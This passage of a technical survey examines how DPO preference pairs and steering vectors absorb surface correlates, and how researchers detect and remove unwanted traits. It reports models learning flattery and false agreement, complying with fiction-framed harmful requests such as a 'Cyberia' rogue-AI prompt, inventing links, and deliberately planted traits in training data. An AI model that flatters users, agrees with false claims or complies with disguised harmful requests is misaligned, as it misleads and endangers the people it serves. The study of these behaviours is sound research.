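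This resembles Razin and colleagues' finding that similar responses cause displacement, but it doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same, because changes in likelihood during training didn't predict which source would work best. Another result is consistent with that mechanism. After the 14-billion-parameter model trained against its own latest failures, its success rate rose from 61.7% to 63.3% when it chose the most likely token at every step, but fell from 60.2% to 58.2% when it sampled randomly. Probability may have spread to more varied programs, many of them wrong.

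These results contradict Pan and colleagues less than they seem to. Changing the rejected side moved scores by a few points in both studies. Cai and colleagues held the chosen programs fixed, so they couldn't compare that effect with the effect of improving the chosen programs. Their best pairs were mixed-source pairs with a fixed label, the kind that did badly in safety training. Their models had already learned to imitate GPT-4o, and unit tests can't detect a change in style, so the method may still teach surface correlates.

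### When the rejected side matters

The two sides of a pair may also matter at different stages of training. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) trained models on UltraFeedback and recorded the final model's answers to new prompts. They then measured whether the chosen and rejected halves of the DPO gradient at earlier checkpoints pointed towards or away from those answers.

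For new prompts from UltraFeedback, the chosen half had the larger effect throughout training. For prompts from a different dataset, the chosen half had the larger effect early in training and the rejected half did later, and at each stage the weaker half pushed in the opposite direction. Removing the weaker half at either stage lowered the model's win rate, so it seems to have usefully restrained the stronger one.

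Lee and colleagues found a similar but small effect in mathematics training. Their models scored about 57.2% on science questions when the rejected solutions were wrong and 56.7% when they were right, whether or not the chosen solutions were correct. Half a point is weak evidence, but both studies suggest that the rejected side matters more on tasks unlike the training data. This may help explain why Pan and colleagues, who mostly tested general chat and common benchmarks, found the rejected side less important.

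Wang and colleagues measured progress towards the final model's output, whether good or bad, so their method can't show whether the rejected responses taught the model to avoid the intended feature. They also discuss Ren and Sutherland's earlier finding that lowering the probability of a single response shifts that probability mainly to responses the model was already likely to give.

When training makes one response less likely, other responses become more likely, and in a sycophantic model those may be other ways of agreeing. Suppose a model responds to a false claim with one of three phrasings of agreement, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 25%, and corrects the user the other 5% of the time. If training eliminates the most common phrasing and the remaining responses gain its probability in proportion to their own, the model still agrees about 92% of the time. To reduce agreement further,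 training has to make all the agreeing phrasings less likely or make the correction more likely.

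## Directions that contrasting texts pick out inside a model

A model that agrees with false claims in many wordings may represent them all similarly. If it does, one change to its activations could make every wording less likely. Researchers look for such a change by running contrasting texts through the model and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The result is a steering vector, a direction they can add to the activations while the model writes. The contrasting texts are often built like preference pairs, so they can also contain surface correlates.

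### A difference of means

Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, use the standard formula:

$$v=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}h(x)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}h(x),\qquad h'=h+\alpha v.$$

The set $P$ contains texts that show the wanted behaviour, and $N$ contains texts that show the unwanted one. The vector $h(x)$ holds the model's activations at a chosen layer, usually at the last token of the text $x$. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the steering vector affects generation.

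In this invented example, a model's activations consist of only two numbers, one for correcting the user and one for reply length. A researcher collects a correcting reply and an agreeing reply to each of four false claims.

| Claim | Correcting reply | Agreeing reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 5) | (−1, 2) | (2, 3) |
| 2 | (1, 3) | (−1, 6) | (2, −3) |
| 3 | (1, 6) | (−1, 3) | (2, 3) |
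| 4 | (1, 4) | (−1, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Average | (1, 4.5) | (−1, 3) | (2, 1.5) |

The correcting reply is longer in three of the four pairs, so the steering vector, (2, 1.5), pushes the model towards longer replies as well as towards corrections. If the correcting reply were longer in only two pairs, the vector would be (2, 0). The two replies in each pair would still differ in length by 3, but the differences would cancel in the average. A property that differs in the same direction in every pair stays in the vector, even if the difference is small.

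The average also doesn't depend on which replies the researcher paired together, since it is the difference between two overall means. In the log-linear model, DPO's first step follows the same mean difference, but its final weights also depend on how the feature differences correlate, which the pairing affects.

Wang and colleagues warn that length, syntax and answer format can all leave artifacts in a steering vector. They build vectors that replace one word with another, using a list of clues for each word. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", for example, they include "money" and "finance" in both lists, but "teller" only in the list for "bank" and "bonds" only in the list for "treasury". The shared clues should largely cancel. They discard pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens, and after three further filters about 130 of every 500 pairs remain. On sentences that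 called for the original word, the vectors moved Llama-3.1-8B's completions towards the new one by an average of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.18 on unrelated sentences.

### Faults of the method and faults of the pairs

Combining good pairs badly can also produce a bad vector. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared four ways of computing a vector from the same pairs, at the same layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The first is the difference of means. The second applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, to the differences within pairs, and the third applies it to all the activations. The fourth trains a classifier to tell the two sets of texts apart and uses its weights as the vector.

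In the four-claim example, PCA on the differences would return a pure length direction, even though length is balanced across the pairs. The difference in correction is 2 in every pair, so only the difference in length varies, switching between 3 and −3. Better pairs would not fix this failure, because it comes from the method.

The table averages Im and Li's results over seven behaviours, such as refusal and accepting correction from humans. Each test question had two possible answers. The last column gives the change in the target answer's probability, in percentage points, for only the questions on which the model already favoured that answer.

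| Method | Accuracy after steering | Change where the model was already right |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 75% | −27 |
| PCA on differences | 53% | −5 |
| PCA on all activations | 53% | −6 |
| Classifier | 57% | +8 |

The difference of means had the highest accuracy for every behaviour. The classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction but was much shorter. When the model wrote free-form answers instead, the classifier did better on three of the seven behaviours.

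Im and Li also prove that the difference of means minimizes the average squared distance between steered negative activations and their positive partners. For any steering vector $v$, this average equals the spread of the differences around their mean plus the squared distance from $v$ to that mean. Only the second term depends on $v$, and it is zero when $v$ equals the mean. The difference of means is therefore the best vector for turning one set of activations into the other, including any difference in reply length, but that doesn't make it best at isolating a behaviour. In the four-claim example, a classifier trained for long enough would ignore length, because correction alone separates the replies perfectly.

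The proof also covers only negative examples, which may explain the large drop in the last column. A vector fitted to move agreeing replies towards correcting ones can push too far when the reply already corrects the user.

### Why some vectors work better than others

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, each computed as a difference of means. Each behaviour had its own set of two-choice questions. For example, a question in one set asked whether the model would take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The model read each question once with the answer that matched the behaviour and once with the other. Braun computed each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

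Steering made the intended answer less likely relative to the alternative on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Behaviours whose individual pairs agreed more closely had larger steering effects and fewer of these reversals. Braun measured agreement as the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average difference, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Vectors also worked better when the positive and negative activations overlapped less along the vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

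More pairs would not have helped much, because for most behaviours a vector from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500. The average converges quickly, whether or not it converges on the intended feature.

Braun then varied the text around the questions in seven ways, such as adding examples or an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. For the same behaviour, the resulting vectors had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but their average effects were similar and no version was clearly the best. So two vectors can both change behaviour as intended and still be almost perpendicular. The vectors differed partly because Braun recorded activations after the model had read the answer in some versions, and when it was about to give one in others, which requires different computations.

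When the prompts contained an instruction but no answer, vectors from ten pairs nearly matched the final vector for most behaviours. These vectors were no more reliable at steering than the others. The differences between the prompts in each pair probably agreed partly because every pair contained the same two instructions. Agreement among pairs shows that something differs consistently, but it could be a surface feature that correlates with the behaviour.

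### Correct answers and likely answers

A set of pairs can also have a consistent difference that isn't visible in the text. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that directions for correctness, safety and similar properties mostly reflect how much probability the model gives each answer. They define an answer's basin as all the continuations that give that answer, and the basin's mass as their total probability. A correct answer's basin often has more mass than a wrong answer's, so a vector computed from correct and wrong answers could represent either correctness or mass.

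To separate an answer's correctness from the probability the model gives it, researchers built vectors from two kinds of question. In aligned questions, the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one, and in conflicting questions it did the reverse. They used 80 pairs of each kind and always subtracted the wrong answer's activations from the correct one's. For two models and three datasets, the aligned and conflicting vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions in a two-dimensional projection.

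The projection may exaggerate this result. Yu and colleagues chose its axes by PCA on both sets of differences together, and PCA favours the directions along which the data vary most. If the two vectors shared a large, constant component for correctness and differed only in a component for probability, the projection could omit the shared component and make the vectors look opposite. Their cosine similarity in the full activation space would be more informative.

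Two other experiments don't depend on the projection. In the first, Yu and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise correct answers, using either aligned or conflicting questions, and tested both on the same new questions against a baseline that used the average log-probability of the answer's text. In all twelve combinations of four models and three datasets, the classifier trained on aligned questions scored above the baseline and the one trained on conflicting questions scored below it. In the second, they trained classifiers on pairs of wrong answers, labelled only by which answer the model assigned a higher probability. For Qwen2.5-7B, such a classifier chose the correct answer to 78% of new science questions, compared with 50% for the baseline.

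In the steering experiment, researchers added the same vector to Gemma-3-4B's activations on different questions. They had built the vector to promote correct answers, but it instead strengthened the model's preference for whichever answer it already leaned towards, correct or wrong.

If a fairly honest model generates both replies in a pair, it may be more likely to produce the correction than the agreement. If a stronger model writes the correction, the original model may be much less likely to produce it than its own agreement. The labels are the same in both cases, but a vector computed from the pairs could partly represent likely text in the first case and unlikely text in the second. This is an extrapolation, since Yu and colleagues mostly studied short answers from fixed lists, not whole replies.

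### A vector for a label

The intended feature can also be inseparable from a particular word. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a premise ("entailment") or contradicts it. The model almost always answered "entailment". It correctly labeled nearly all entailments, such as "Bob is a friend of Alice" given the premise "Alice is a friend of Bob", but missed all 4,957 contradictions, such as "Alice is married to Alice" given the premise "Alice is married to Bob".

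They computed a vector from the difference between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong. But the model was right only when the answer was "entailment", so this was also the difference between the two labels. Applying the vector only to the contradiction rules raised accuracy on them to 100%, which made it look as if the vector had fixed the model's reasoning.

Their cross-rule transfer test applies the same vector to rules that the model already handles well. A real repair should not change those answers, but accuracy on 500 entailment questions fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, with 298 answers changing to "contradiction". Steering only the token that gives the label produced the full improvement on contradictions, while steering only the reasoning before it had no effect. On three other reasoning tests, adding a fixed bonus to the label's score matched the vector's accuracy.

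These controls support Yuan and Vlachos's conclusion that the vector promotes a label, but parts of the paper are hard to reconcile. Their formula subtracts failures, which are contradictions, from successes, which are entailments. Adding the result should favour "entailment", yet it shifted the model's answers away from that label. They also write that no steering strength corrected the contradictions without damaging the entailments. But their results table gives 100% accuracy on the full mixed test at strengths from 0.25 to 1, and 68% at 1.5, the strength they used for the transfer test. If the table is right, weaker steering corrected the contradictions without damaging the entailments, and accuracy fell at 1.5 because the steering was too strong.

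A trainer's edited pairs could have the same problem if every correction begins with "No". The vector might then represent little more than that word, even if the replies were equally long. As with DPO, the trainer can fix this by varying how the corrections open and adding true claims, for which "No" is the wrong answer.

### What DPO changes inside a model

Unlike steering, DPO changes a model's weights. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of what those changes do. They trained GPT-2 Medium and Llama 2-7B to write less toxic text, using 24,576 pairs built from Wikipedia prompts. GPT-2 wrote the chosen continuation normally. For the rejected one, they steered GPT-2's activations towards toxicity as it wrote, using a linear probe trained to recognise toxic comments.

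After DPO training, GPT-2's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke insults, but every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The neurons that promote toxic words were still there. A neuron is a unit that adds its own fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how active it is. Small changes in many earlier neurons added up to a fairly consistent shift in the activations, which kept the toxic neurons from switching on. Making seven of the toxic neurons easier to activate brought the score back to 0.458. The researchers didn't find the same shift in Llama 2, where DPO turned the toxic neurons down through the gates that control them.

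A steering vector seems able to reproduce the offset in GPT-2. When Lee and colleagues subtracted the probe's direction from the model's activations before DPO training, toxicity fell to 0.245, close to the DPO result. But they don't report the angle between the probe and the offset in their main results. Two different directions can both reduce insults, as Braun found with vectors for other behaviours.

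Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the effect the toxic neurons explain. They trained four models on the same kind of pairs, then set selected neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO. The table shows the resulting drop in toxicity as a share of the drop from DPO, with the effect of subtracting a toxicity probe for comparison.

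| Change to the original model | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 most toxic neurons set to trained values | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| Probe subtracted | 70% | 63% | 94% | 50% |
| Four large groups of neurons set to trained values | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

The most toxic neurons account for at most a quarter of the effect. The four large groups, which make up about half of all neurons, contain every neuron whose change moved the activations away from the probe's toxic direction. Changes to the other neurons moved the activations towards toxicity, so leaving those changes out can reduce toxicity more than DPO does. DPO made many small changes, some of which worked against each other, rather than simply suppressing a toxic part of the network.

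Subtracting the probe reduced toxicity less than DPO did in all four models, possibly because DPO also used other directions. However, Yang and colleagues limited the probe's strength to protect text quality, and stronger steering reduced toxicity further. Toxicity also may not be a single direction. When they separated it into three directions in GPT-2, many neurons pointed towards one kind of toxicity and away from another.

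### Does DPO act like one steering vector?

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) go further in *D-STEER*, arguing that DPO mostly adds a single vector to a model's activations and therefore teaches the model how to behave but not what to believe. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on two public preference datasets and compared its final-layer activations on new prompts before and after training. For most prompts, the shift in activations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average shift. Subtracting the average shift from the trained model's activations nearly restored its original behaviour.

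If most shifts are close to the average, subtracting the average will return most activations to roughly where they started. The reversal therefore follows largely from the cosine result, although it does confirm that the change needed little else in the final layer. The training settings may also have favoured a simple shift, because Raina and colleagues used $\beta=1$, which keeps the model close to the reference model, and small changes are more likely to look linear. Training on the chosen responses alone might produce an equally consistent shift, so including that control would make the result more informative.

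The link between the shift and the pairs is even weaker. Raina and colleagues derive the shift's direction from the output vectors of a chosen and a rejected token, much as *MetaSteer* does for a single next token. They then apply the result to whole responses, but it is exact only at the first token that differs. Each pair also contributes different token vectors. Raina and colleagues use the same symbol for this theoretical direction and the average shift they measured, but they don't report the angle between them.

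The experiments measure toxicity, similarity to reference answers and ratings of the model's output, so they don't test what the model believes. A change along one direction could alter what a model treats as true, even though a more complicated change might not. Researchers could test belief by checking whether the model gives consistent answers to rephrased questions, or relies on the same facts when solving a problem. Lee and colleagues' finding that toxic neurons survive training doesn't show whether beliefs changed, because the ability to write an insult isn't a belief.

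For false agreement, changing the model's behaviour without changing its belief would be a good outcome, since the model already represents the claim as false.

The neuron-level results are consistent with a single overall shift, because thousands of small changes can add up to one direction. In that case, the toxicity studies describe how the network produces the shift, and *D-STEER* describes the sum. But the sum need not be the toxicity direction or the direction a researcher would compute from the pairs.

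### From the extracted direction to the trained one

Research on steering vectors shows that the choice of contrasting texts affects the resulting direction, and research on DPO shows how training shifts a model's activations. Together, these findings don't establish that DPO shifts activations along the steering vector for its own training pairs, and there are several reasons why it might not.

Even in the log-linear model, the two directions can differ. For the "constant trace" pairs, the mean difference is mostly correction, while the approximate DPO solution puts all the weight on the trace. In a real model, the two methods also use activations from different points in the text. A steering vector usually compares activations after the model has processed the two replies, while DPO changes the activations used to predict each token, including the first. If a pair differs only in "No" and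 "Yes", the steering vector compares the activations after those words, while DPO changes the activations used to predict them.

None of the studies in this section reports the angle between a vector computed from a set of preference pairs and the shift from DPO training on the same pairs. Methods that use activation differences to trace a trained behaviour back to particular pairs depend on the vector and the shift being related. Yang and colleagues come closest to testing this, since they measure DPO's changes along a separate toxicity direction. But that direction comes from labelled comments, so we can't tell from it how the construction of the pairs affected training.

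A researcher could test this by computing the difference of means for a set of pairs, training on those pairs with DPO, and comparing that vector with the average shift in activations on new prompts at the same layer and token position. Repeating the test with minimal-edit, self-generated and natural pairs for the same prompts would show whether the two directions change together. A high cosine similarity would not establish that the shared direction causes the new behaviour. To check that, the researcher could remove the direction from the trained model's activations and see whether the false agreement returns.

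## Checking the pairs before training

With DPO, a model learns from the differences between chosen and rejected responses, so a trainer can check her pairs before training for surface features that correlate with the labels. The simplest way is to try to predict the labels without using the meaning of the responses.

### Predicting the label from surface features

The trainer first measures properties unrelated to the intended feature, such as each response's length, its number of bullet points and which model wrote it. She fits a logistic regression to the differences in these properties between the two responses in each pair, using half of the pairs, then counts how often it correctly identifies the chosen response in the other half. Guessing would give 50%. If the regression does much better, a model could lower its loss a good deal without learning the intended feature.

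Suppose she has 1,000 pairs of replies to false claims, with these invented counts.

| Replies in the pair | Chosen reply is longer | Chosen reply is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen corrects, rejected agrees | 480 | 120 |
| Chosen agrees, rejected corrects | 60 | 40 |
| Both correct or both agree | 210 | 90 |

Always picking the longer reply finds the chosen one in 750 pairs, or 75%. Picking the reply that corrects the user, and guessing when both or neither do, is also right 75% of the time. Picking by correction first and using length to break ties is right 81% of the time, so correction adds only six percentage points to what length already predicts.

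A regression on both features shows how a model might weight them. Correcting the user adds about 1.59 to a reply's margin and being longer adds about 0.87, so length gets more than half as much weight as correction. The two features conflict only in the 180 pairs where the shorter reply corrects the user, and the correcting reply wins 120 of those.

The trainer could keep the 120 pairs in which the chosen reply corrects and is shorter, add a random 120 of the 480 in which it corrects and is longer, and discard the rest. Length would then no longer predict the label, while correction always would, but she would have lost three quarters of her data. This remedy fails for mixed-source pairs in which one author's response is always chosen, because there are no exceptions to keep. She would need new pairs in which the other author's response is the better one.

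Some developers limit the size of the difference instead. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes dropping any self-generated pair in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This removes the largest gaps, but the remaining ones can still favour the same side. Geng and colleagues' model learned to write far too many bold headings from pairs with three headings against two, a ratio of exactly 1.5.

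Surface checks find more in some datasets than in others. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate AI responses, the model that wrote a response and the response's position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding all the measured text features raised this only to 25.6%, and length had the strongest association among them. Part of the model's effect is probably real quality, since better models write better answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined a dataset in which chosen responses were slightly longer on average, but neither length nor similarity alone was enough to distinguish chosen from rejected responses. Properties that weren't measured might still distinguish them.

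### Searching without a list

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) searched for differences that nobody had listed in advance. Movva and colleagues had used SAEs on text embeddings to describe human votes. Bhalla and colleagues instead trained an SAE on the activations of the model they were about to train with DPO, so the SAE's features reflect distinctions that this model already makes. They then ran DPO to test their predictions.

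Their main dataset was Dolci, about 260,000 preference pairs that the research institute Ai2 built for its Olmo 3 models. The SAE has about 65,000 features. Single features can be very narrow, so the researchers grouped those that tend to fire on the same texts into 814 clusters.

One test starts from the responses. The researchers sort the pairs into 512 topics according to which clusters are active in either response, ignoring the labels. Sorting by the difference between chosen and rejected responses would make a later test for such a difference circular. They then give pair $i$ a score $u_{i,m}$ on each cluster $m$. A feature counts as +1 if it fires on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case and 0 otherwise, and the score is the average over the cluster's features. Finally, they take the average score of the pairs in topic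 $k$ and subtract the average score of all the other pairs:

$$\Delta_{k,m}=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{topic }k}(u_{i,m})-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{other pairs}}(u_{i,m}).$$

As a hypothetical example, if refusal features averaged −0.20 in pairs about fictional crimes and +0.05 elsewhere, $\Delta$ would be −0.25, meaning the labels would discourage refusal more in that topic than in the rest of the data. To avoid reporting noise, the researchers split the data in half, keep only results with the same sign in both halves, and rank them by the smaller of the two effects.

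Subtracting the average of the other pairs removes differences that appear across the whole dataset. This is useful if chosen responses are longer throughout, since long responses activate more features of every kind. But it also hides any habit that all the chosen responses show to the same degree, like the constant trace in the earlier example, because $\Delta$ is then zero in every topic. A trainer can look for such a habit by also checking the plain average of $u$.

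The other test selects the pairs whose prompts most strongly activate a cluster of prompt features, then checks whether their chosen and rejected responses differ in an unusual way. It can therefore distinguish data that rewards refusing dangerous requests from data that rewards refusing harmless ones. It could separate false agreement from genuine agreement in the same way only if the SAE had features that distinguish false claims from true ones.

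Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, has put the Dolci results in a public viewer. Visitors can click a topic or feature cluster on a map to see which side of the pairs it is associated with, how large the difference is and whether the result holds in both halves of the data. Goodfire warns that the significance scores are inflated because the pairs are not independent, and recommends using them only for ranking.

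### What the Dolci pairs teach

Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, first on its example answers and then with DPO on its pairs. They had the model answer Dolci prompts before and after DPO, and compared the change in each feature cluster with their prediction. The response test's predictions matched the actual changes closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.9. The prompt test's predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.58, perhaps because many prompt clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data.

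The higher figure is impressive, but the prompts came from the training data, and the same SAE measured both the prediction and the result. Any behaviour the SAE can't represent would be missing from both.

Many of the differences across the dataset were in style, such as formatting and stock refusal phrases. After DPO, the model used more bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and dashes.

The response test also found pairs that reward compliance with harmful requests, often ones presented as fiction. In one example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, set in a lawless world called "Cyberia", the user asks a rogue AI to find a dealer in some substance, and the chosen response plays along while the rejected one refuses. The average rate of harmful responses on safety benchmarks rose from 15.7% before DPO to 21.7% afterwards. Ai2 (2026) notes that the researchers could trace this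 decline in safety to individual pairs because Dolci is public.

The prompt test found narrower behaviours. Bhalla and colleagues wrote 100 test prompts for each of four of them, then tried to remove each behaviour with the methods described below. The last column gives their best result.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | Best attempt at removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the user's physics question, rated 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
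| Invented links in answers on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Features of an odd genre of fan fiction, rated 1 to 7 | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

In the fan fiction, characters relax in a pond and their flatulence kills the fish. Few trainers would have written a test for that, which is a good reason to search the pairs without a predefined list of features.

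The physics result is closest to the running example, but it concerns praise rather than false agreement. In one Dolci pair, a user complains that nobody ever explains what a photon is. The chosen reply calls the concern "profoundly valid", while the rejected one goes straight to a definition. The user made no false claim, so a pair like this teaches flattery. On a broader suite of 15 sycophancy tests, DPO only slightly changed the model's average score, which was already high. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that most of the sycophancy in three open models predated preference training.

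### The reward as a sum of concept scores

Finding an unwanted concept doesn't remove it. Bhalla and colleagues compare four ways to stop a model from learning one, and they explain all four with the formula for the ideal policy that underlies DPO. They suppose that the reward combines many separate judgements, so that

$$\log\pi^\star(y\mid x)=\log\pi_0(y\mid x)+\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i\log c_i(x,y)+K(x).$$

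Here $\pi_0$ is the model before DPO, and $c_i(x,y)$ is the score that an imagined classifier gives the response for concept $i$, such as accuracy or warmth. $K(x)$ depends only on the prompt. If the labels also favour an unwanted concept $u$, the sum contains a term for it, and that term makes every response with the concept more likely. The researchers call removing this term "explaining away" the concept.

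**Reward shaping** subtracts a multiple of the concept's score from the reward. In DPO, this adds a fixed credit to the margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(m+\lambda\,[s_u(x,y_c)-s_u(x,y_r)]\big).$$

The score $s_u$ estimates $\log c_u$, for example from an SAE feature or a probe, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. In the 1,000 invented pairs, being longer added 0.87 to a reply's margin. If the loss already includes that 0.87 for the longer reply, the best fit gives length no weight in the model and leaves the weight on correction unchanged. Including 2 instead would be too much, and the model would learn to avoid long replies. Reversing the sign of $\lambda$ strengthens a concept.

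Activation steering adds the concept's steering vector during training. The vector makes the model more likely to produce the concept, so the loss puts less pressure on the weights to encode it. The vector is removed after training.

**Inoculation prompting** has a similar effect to reward shaping, but it works by adding an instruction to the training prompt, such as "Use emoji liberally", that is absent when people use the model. In the formatting experiments, only the model in training saw the instruction, while the reference model saw the original prompt. The margin therefore starts out favouring the response with more emojis.

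**Data filtering** removes the pairs, or individual tokens, whose label the concept seems to explain, so training on the remaining data should no longer reinforce the concept.

### Planted traits

To test the four methods on a known problem, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in Dolci. They replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with pairs whose chosen response showed the trait and whose rejected response answered the same prompt neutrally. GPT-4.1-mini wrote both responses, so authorship didn't predict which one was chosen in these pairs. The traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict, and a habit of working the word "goblin" into explanations.

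They also rewrote about 5% of the example answers used before DPO so that those answers showed the trait. Without this step, DPO could teach the trait only with settings that harmed the model's other abilities. Participants in the pirate experiments had a similar problem.

The planted data produced the intended traits. The goblin model, for example, mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, including those on unrelated subjects. Reward shaping, steering and inoculation prompting then reduced the traits substantially and fairly consistently, although the amount varied with the trait and the method.

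Token filtering was less reliable. It suits the goblin habit, which depends on one word, but formality or overconfidence can be spread across a whole answer. Deleting the most formal words from the training signal leaves many slightly formal ones, and the model still learns the tone from them.

These conditions were favourable because the researchers knew which traits they had planted and built a detector for each one from separate examples. On held-out examples, every detector scored at least 0.96 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. A trainer facing an accidental correlate would rarely have such an accurate detector.

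### Removing what was already in the data

The methods gave more mixed results on unintended behaviours that models learned from Dolci. In the formatting experiments, the researchers targeted one habit at a time, such as bold text, and measured the others too. Token filtering and reward shaping did best overall, usually with little loss of accuracy on other tasks. Token filtering probably worked better here than on the planted traits because a bold marker or an emoji is only a few tokens long.

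Reducing one habit often reduced the others. For instance, a probe trained to detect bold text seemed to respond to decorated text in general. SAE features affected the other habits less, but they removed less of the target habit.

For safety, the researchers used the model's refusal direction to score each response. The table shows the average percentage of harmful responses and, in brackets, the percentage of harmless requests answered. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained on Tülu 3's preference data, and the others on Dolci.

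| Model | Before DPO | DPO | With filtering | With steering | With reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 (89) | 21.7 (99) | 15.6 (96) | 5.9 (82) | 4.0 (84) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0 (90) | 13.2 (98) | 5.8 (93) | 9.4 (92) | 1.4 (80) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0 (90) | 14.3 (100) | 5.1 (98) | 11.6 (100) | 3.4 (96) |
| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4 (88) | 19.7 (98) | 5.0 (94) | 17.9 (98) | 0.3 (86) |

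Reward shaping gave the fewest harmful responses for every model, and Bhalla and colleagues consider it the best method. However, three of the four models then answered fewer harmless requests than before DPO. Filtering dropped only the 5% of pairs that most clearly favored compliance over refusal. It left more harmful responses than reward shaping, but the models still answered at least 93% of harmless requests. Which method is better depends on how much the trainer minds unnecessary refusals. The table shows results for each method's best setting, so a new model might do somewhat worse.

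Steering had little effect on the largest model when the researchers applied it to the chosen responses, but applying it instead to the rejected ones lowered the rate of harmful responses to 8.8%. The researchers suggest that the model learns to bypass the vector when the data trains it toward the opposite of what the vector is meant to strengthen. They left out inoculation prompting because it did not consistently improve safety.

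The four narrow behaviours were hardest to remove, and only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. Filtering out the fan-fiction prompts left the score at 3.91, slightly higher than with ordinary DPO. The researchers found a much larger group of similar stories in the example answers used before DPO, so other pairs may have strengthened a habit the model already had.

On the general sycophancy tests, reward shaping brought the model back to roughly its level before DPO, and stronger settings only reduced its accuracy on other tasks. Trainers therefore can't expect correcting the preference signal to remove a behaviour that came mainly from earlier training.

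### Concepts that overlap

Summing concept scores treats the concepts as independent, and Bhalla and colleagues attribute most of their failures to this assumption. For example, bold text is part of a broader style, and sycophancy about physics combines a subject with a way of treating the user. The researchers point out that a developer may want to reduce deference to false premises while keeping politeness and legitimate agreement. Subtracting a single "sycophancy" score could reduce all three.

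Removing one concept can also make the model rely more on another. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty made a model overconfident. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether a bias has been removed, moved to another feature or overcorrected. Optimisation leads the model to write responses unlike those in the set, and two rewards that agree on the old responses may disagree on the new ones. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported the evidence needed to show that the bias was gone.

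An SAE can also miss a concept or split it across features. It may have one feature for bold text in Markdown and another for bold text in LaTeX, so a trainer who uses only the first will leave part of the habit in place. Clustering helps, but it leaves out features that don't fit into a large enough group. On the Dolci pairs, the SAE accounted for 83% of the variance in the model's activations, and the remaining 17% could include something that DPO uses.

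### From the data to the trained model

Even a complete description of the pairs might not be enough to predict what a model will learn. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues searched for ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways (*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, 2026). They asked machine-learning researchers to predict a behaviour that each of 64 datasets would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, while a leading language model was right in 86%. The datasets were small sets of example answers, not preference pairs. The search also favoured datasets with surprising effects, so ordinary data may be easier to judge. Still, a trainer should not rely only on reading a sample of her pairs.

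Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, offer a check that needs neither a list of features nor an SAE. They freeze the model's weights and search for a system prompt that makes the model fit the training data as well as possible, which for preference pairs means the lowest DPO loss. The resulting prompt describes what the data rewards. To find it, they first optimise a string of vectors in place of the prompt. They then have the model put those vectors into words, and they keep the sentences that fit the data best.

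One test of this method used subsets of Tulu 2.5, a real preference dataset, selected for how well each pair agreed with a prompt describing a trait. Training on these subsets made models sycophantic or misaligned, and the method recovered prompts that described the trait. A trainer could run the same check on her own pairs to see whether the prompt it finds is about correcting users or something else, such as writing at length.

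The method can also find traits that a model doesn't learn. In another experiment, the researchers trained a second model on number sequences written by a model that had been told to love a particular animal. In some cases the recovered prompt named the animal, but ordinary training didn't pass the preference on. When the researchers trained only the embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens, some models that had shown no sign of the preference acquired it from the same kind of data.

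## Checking what the trained model learned

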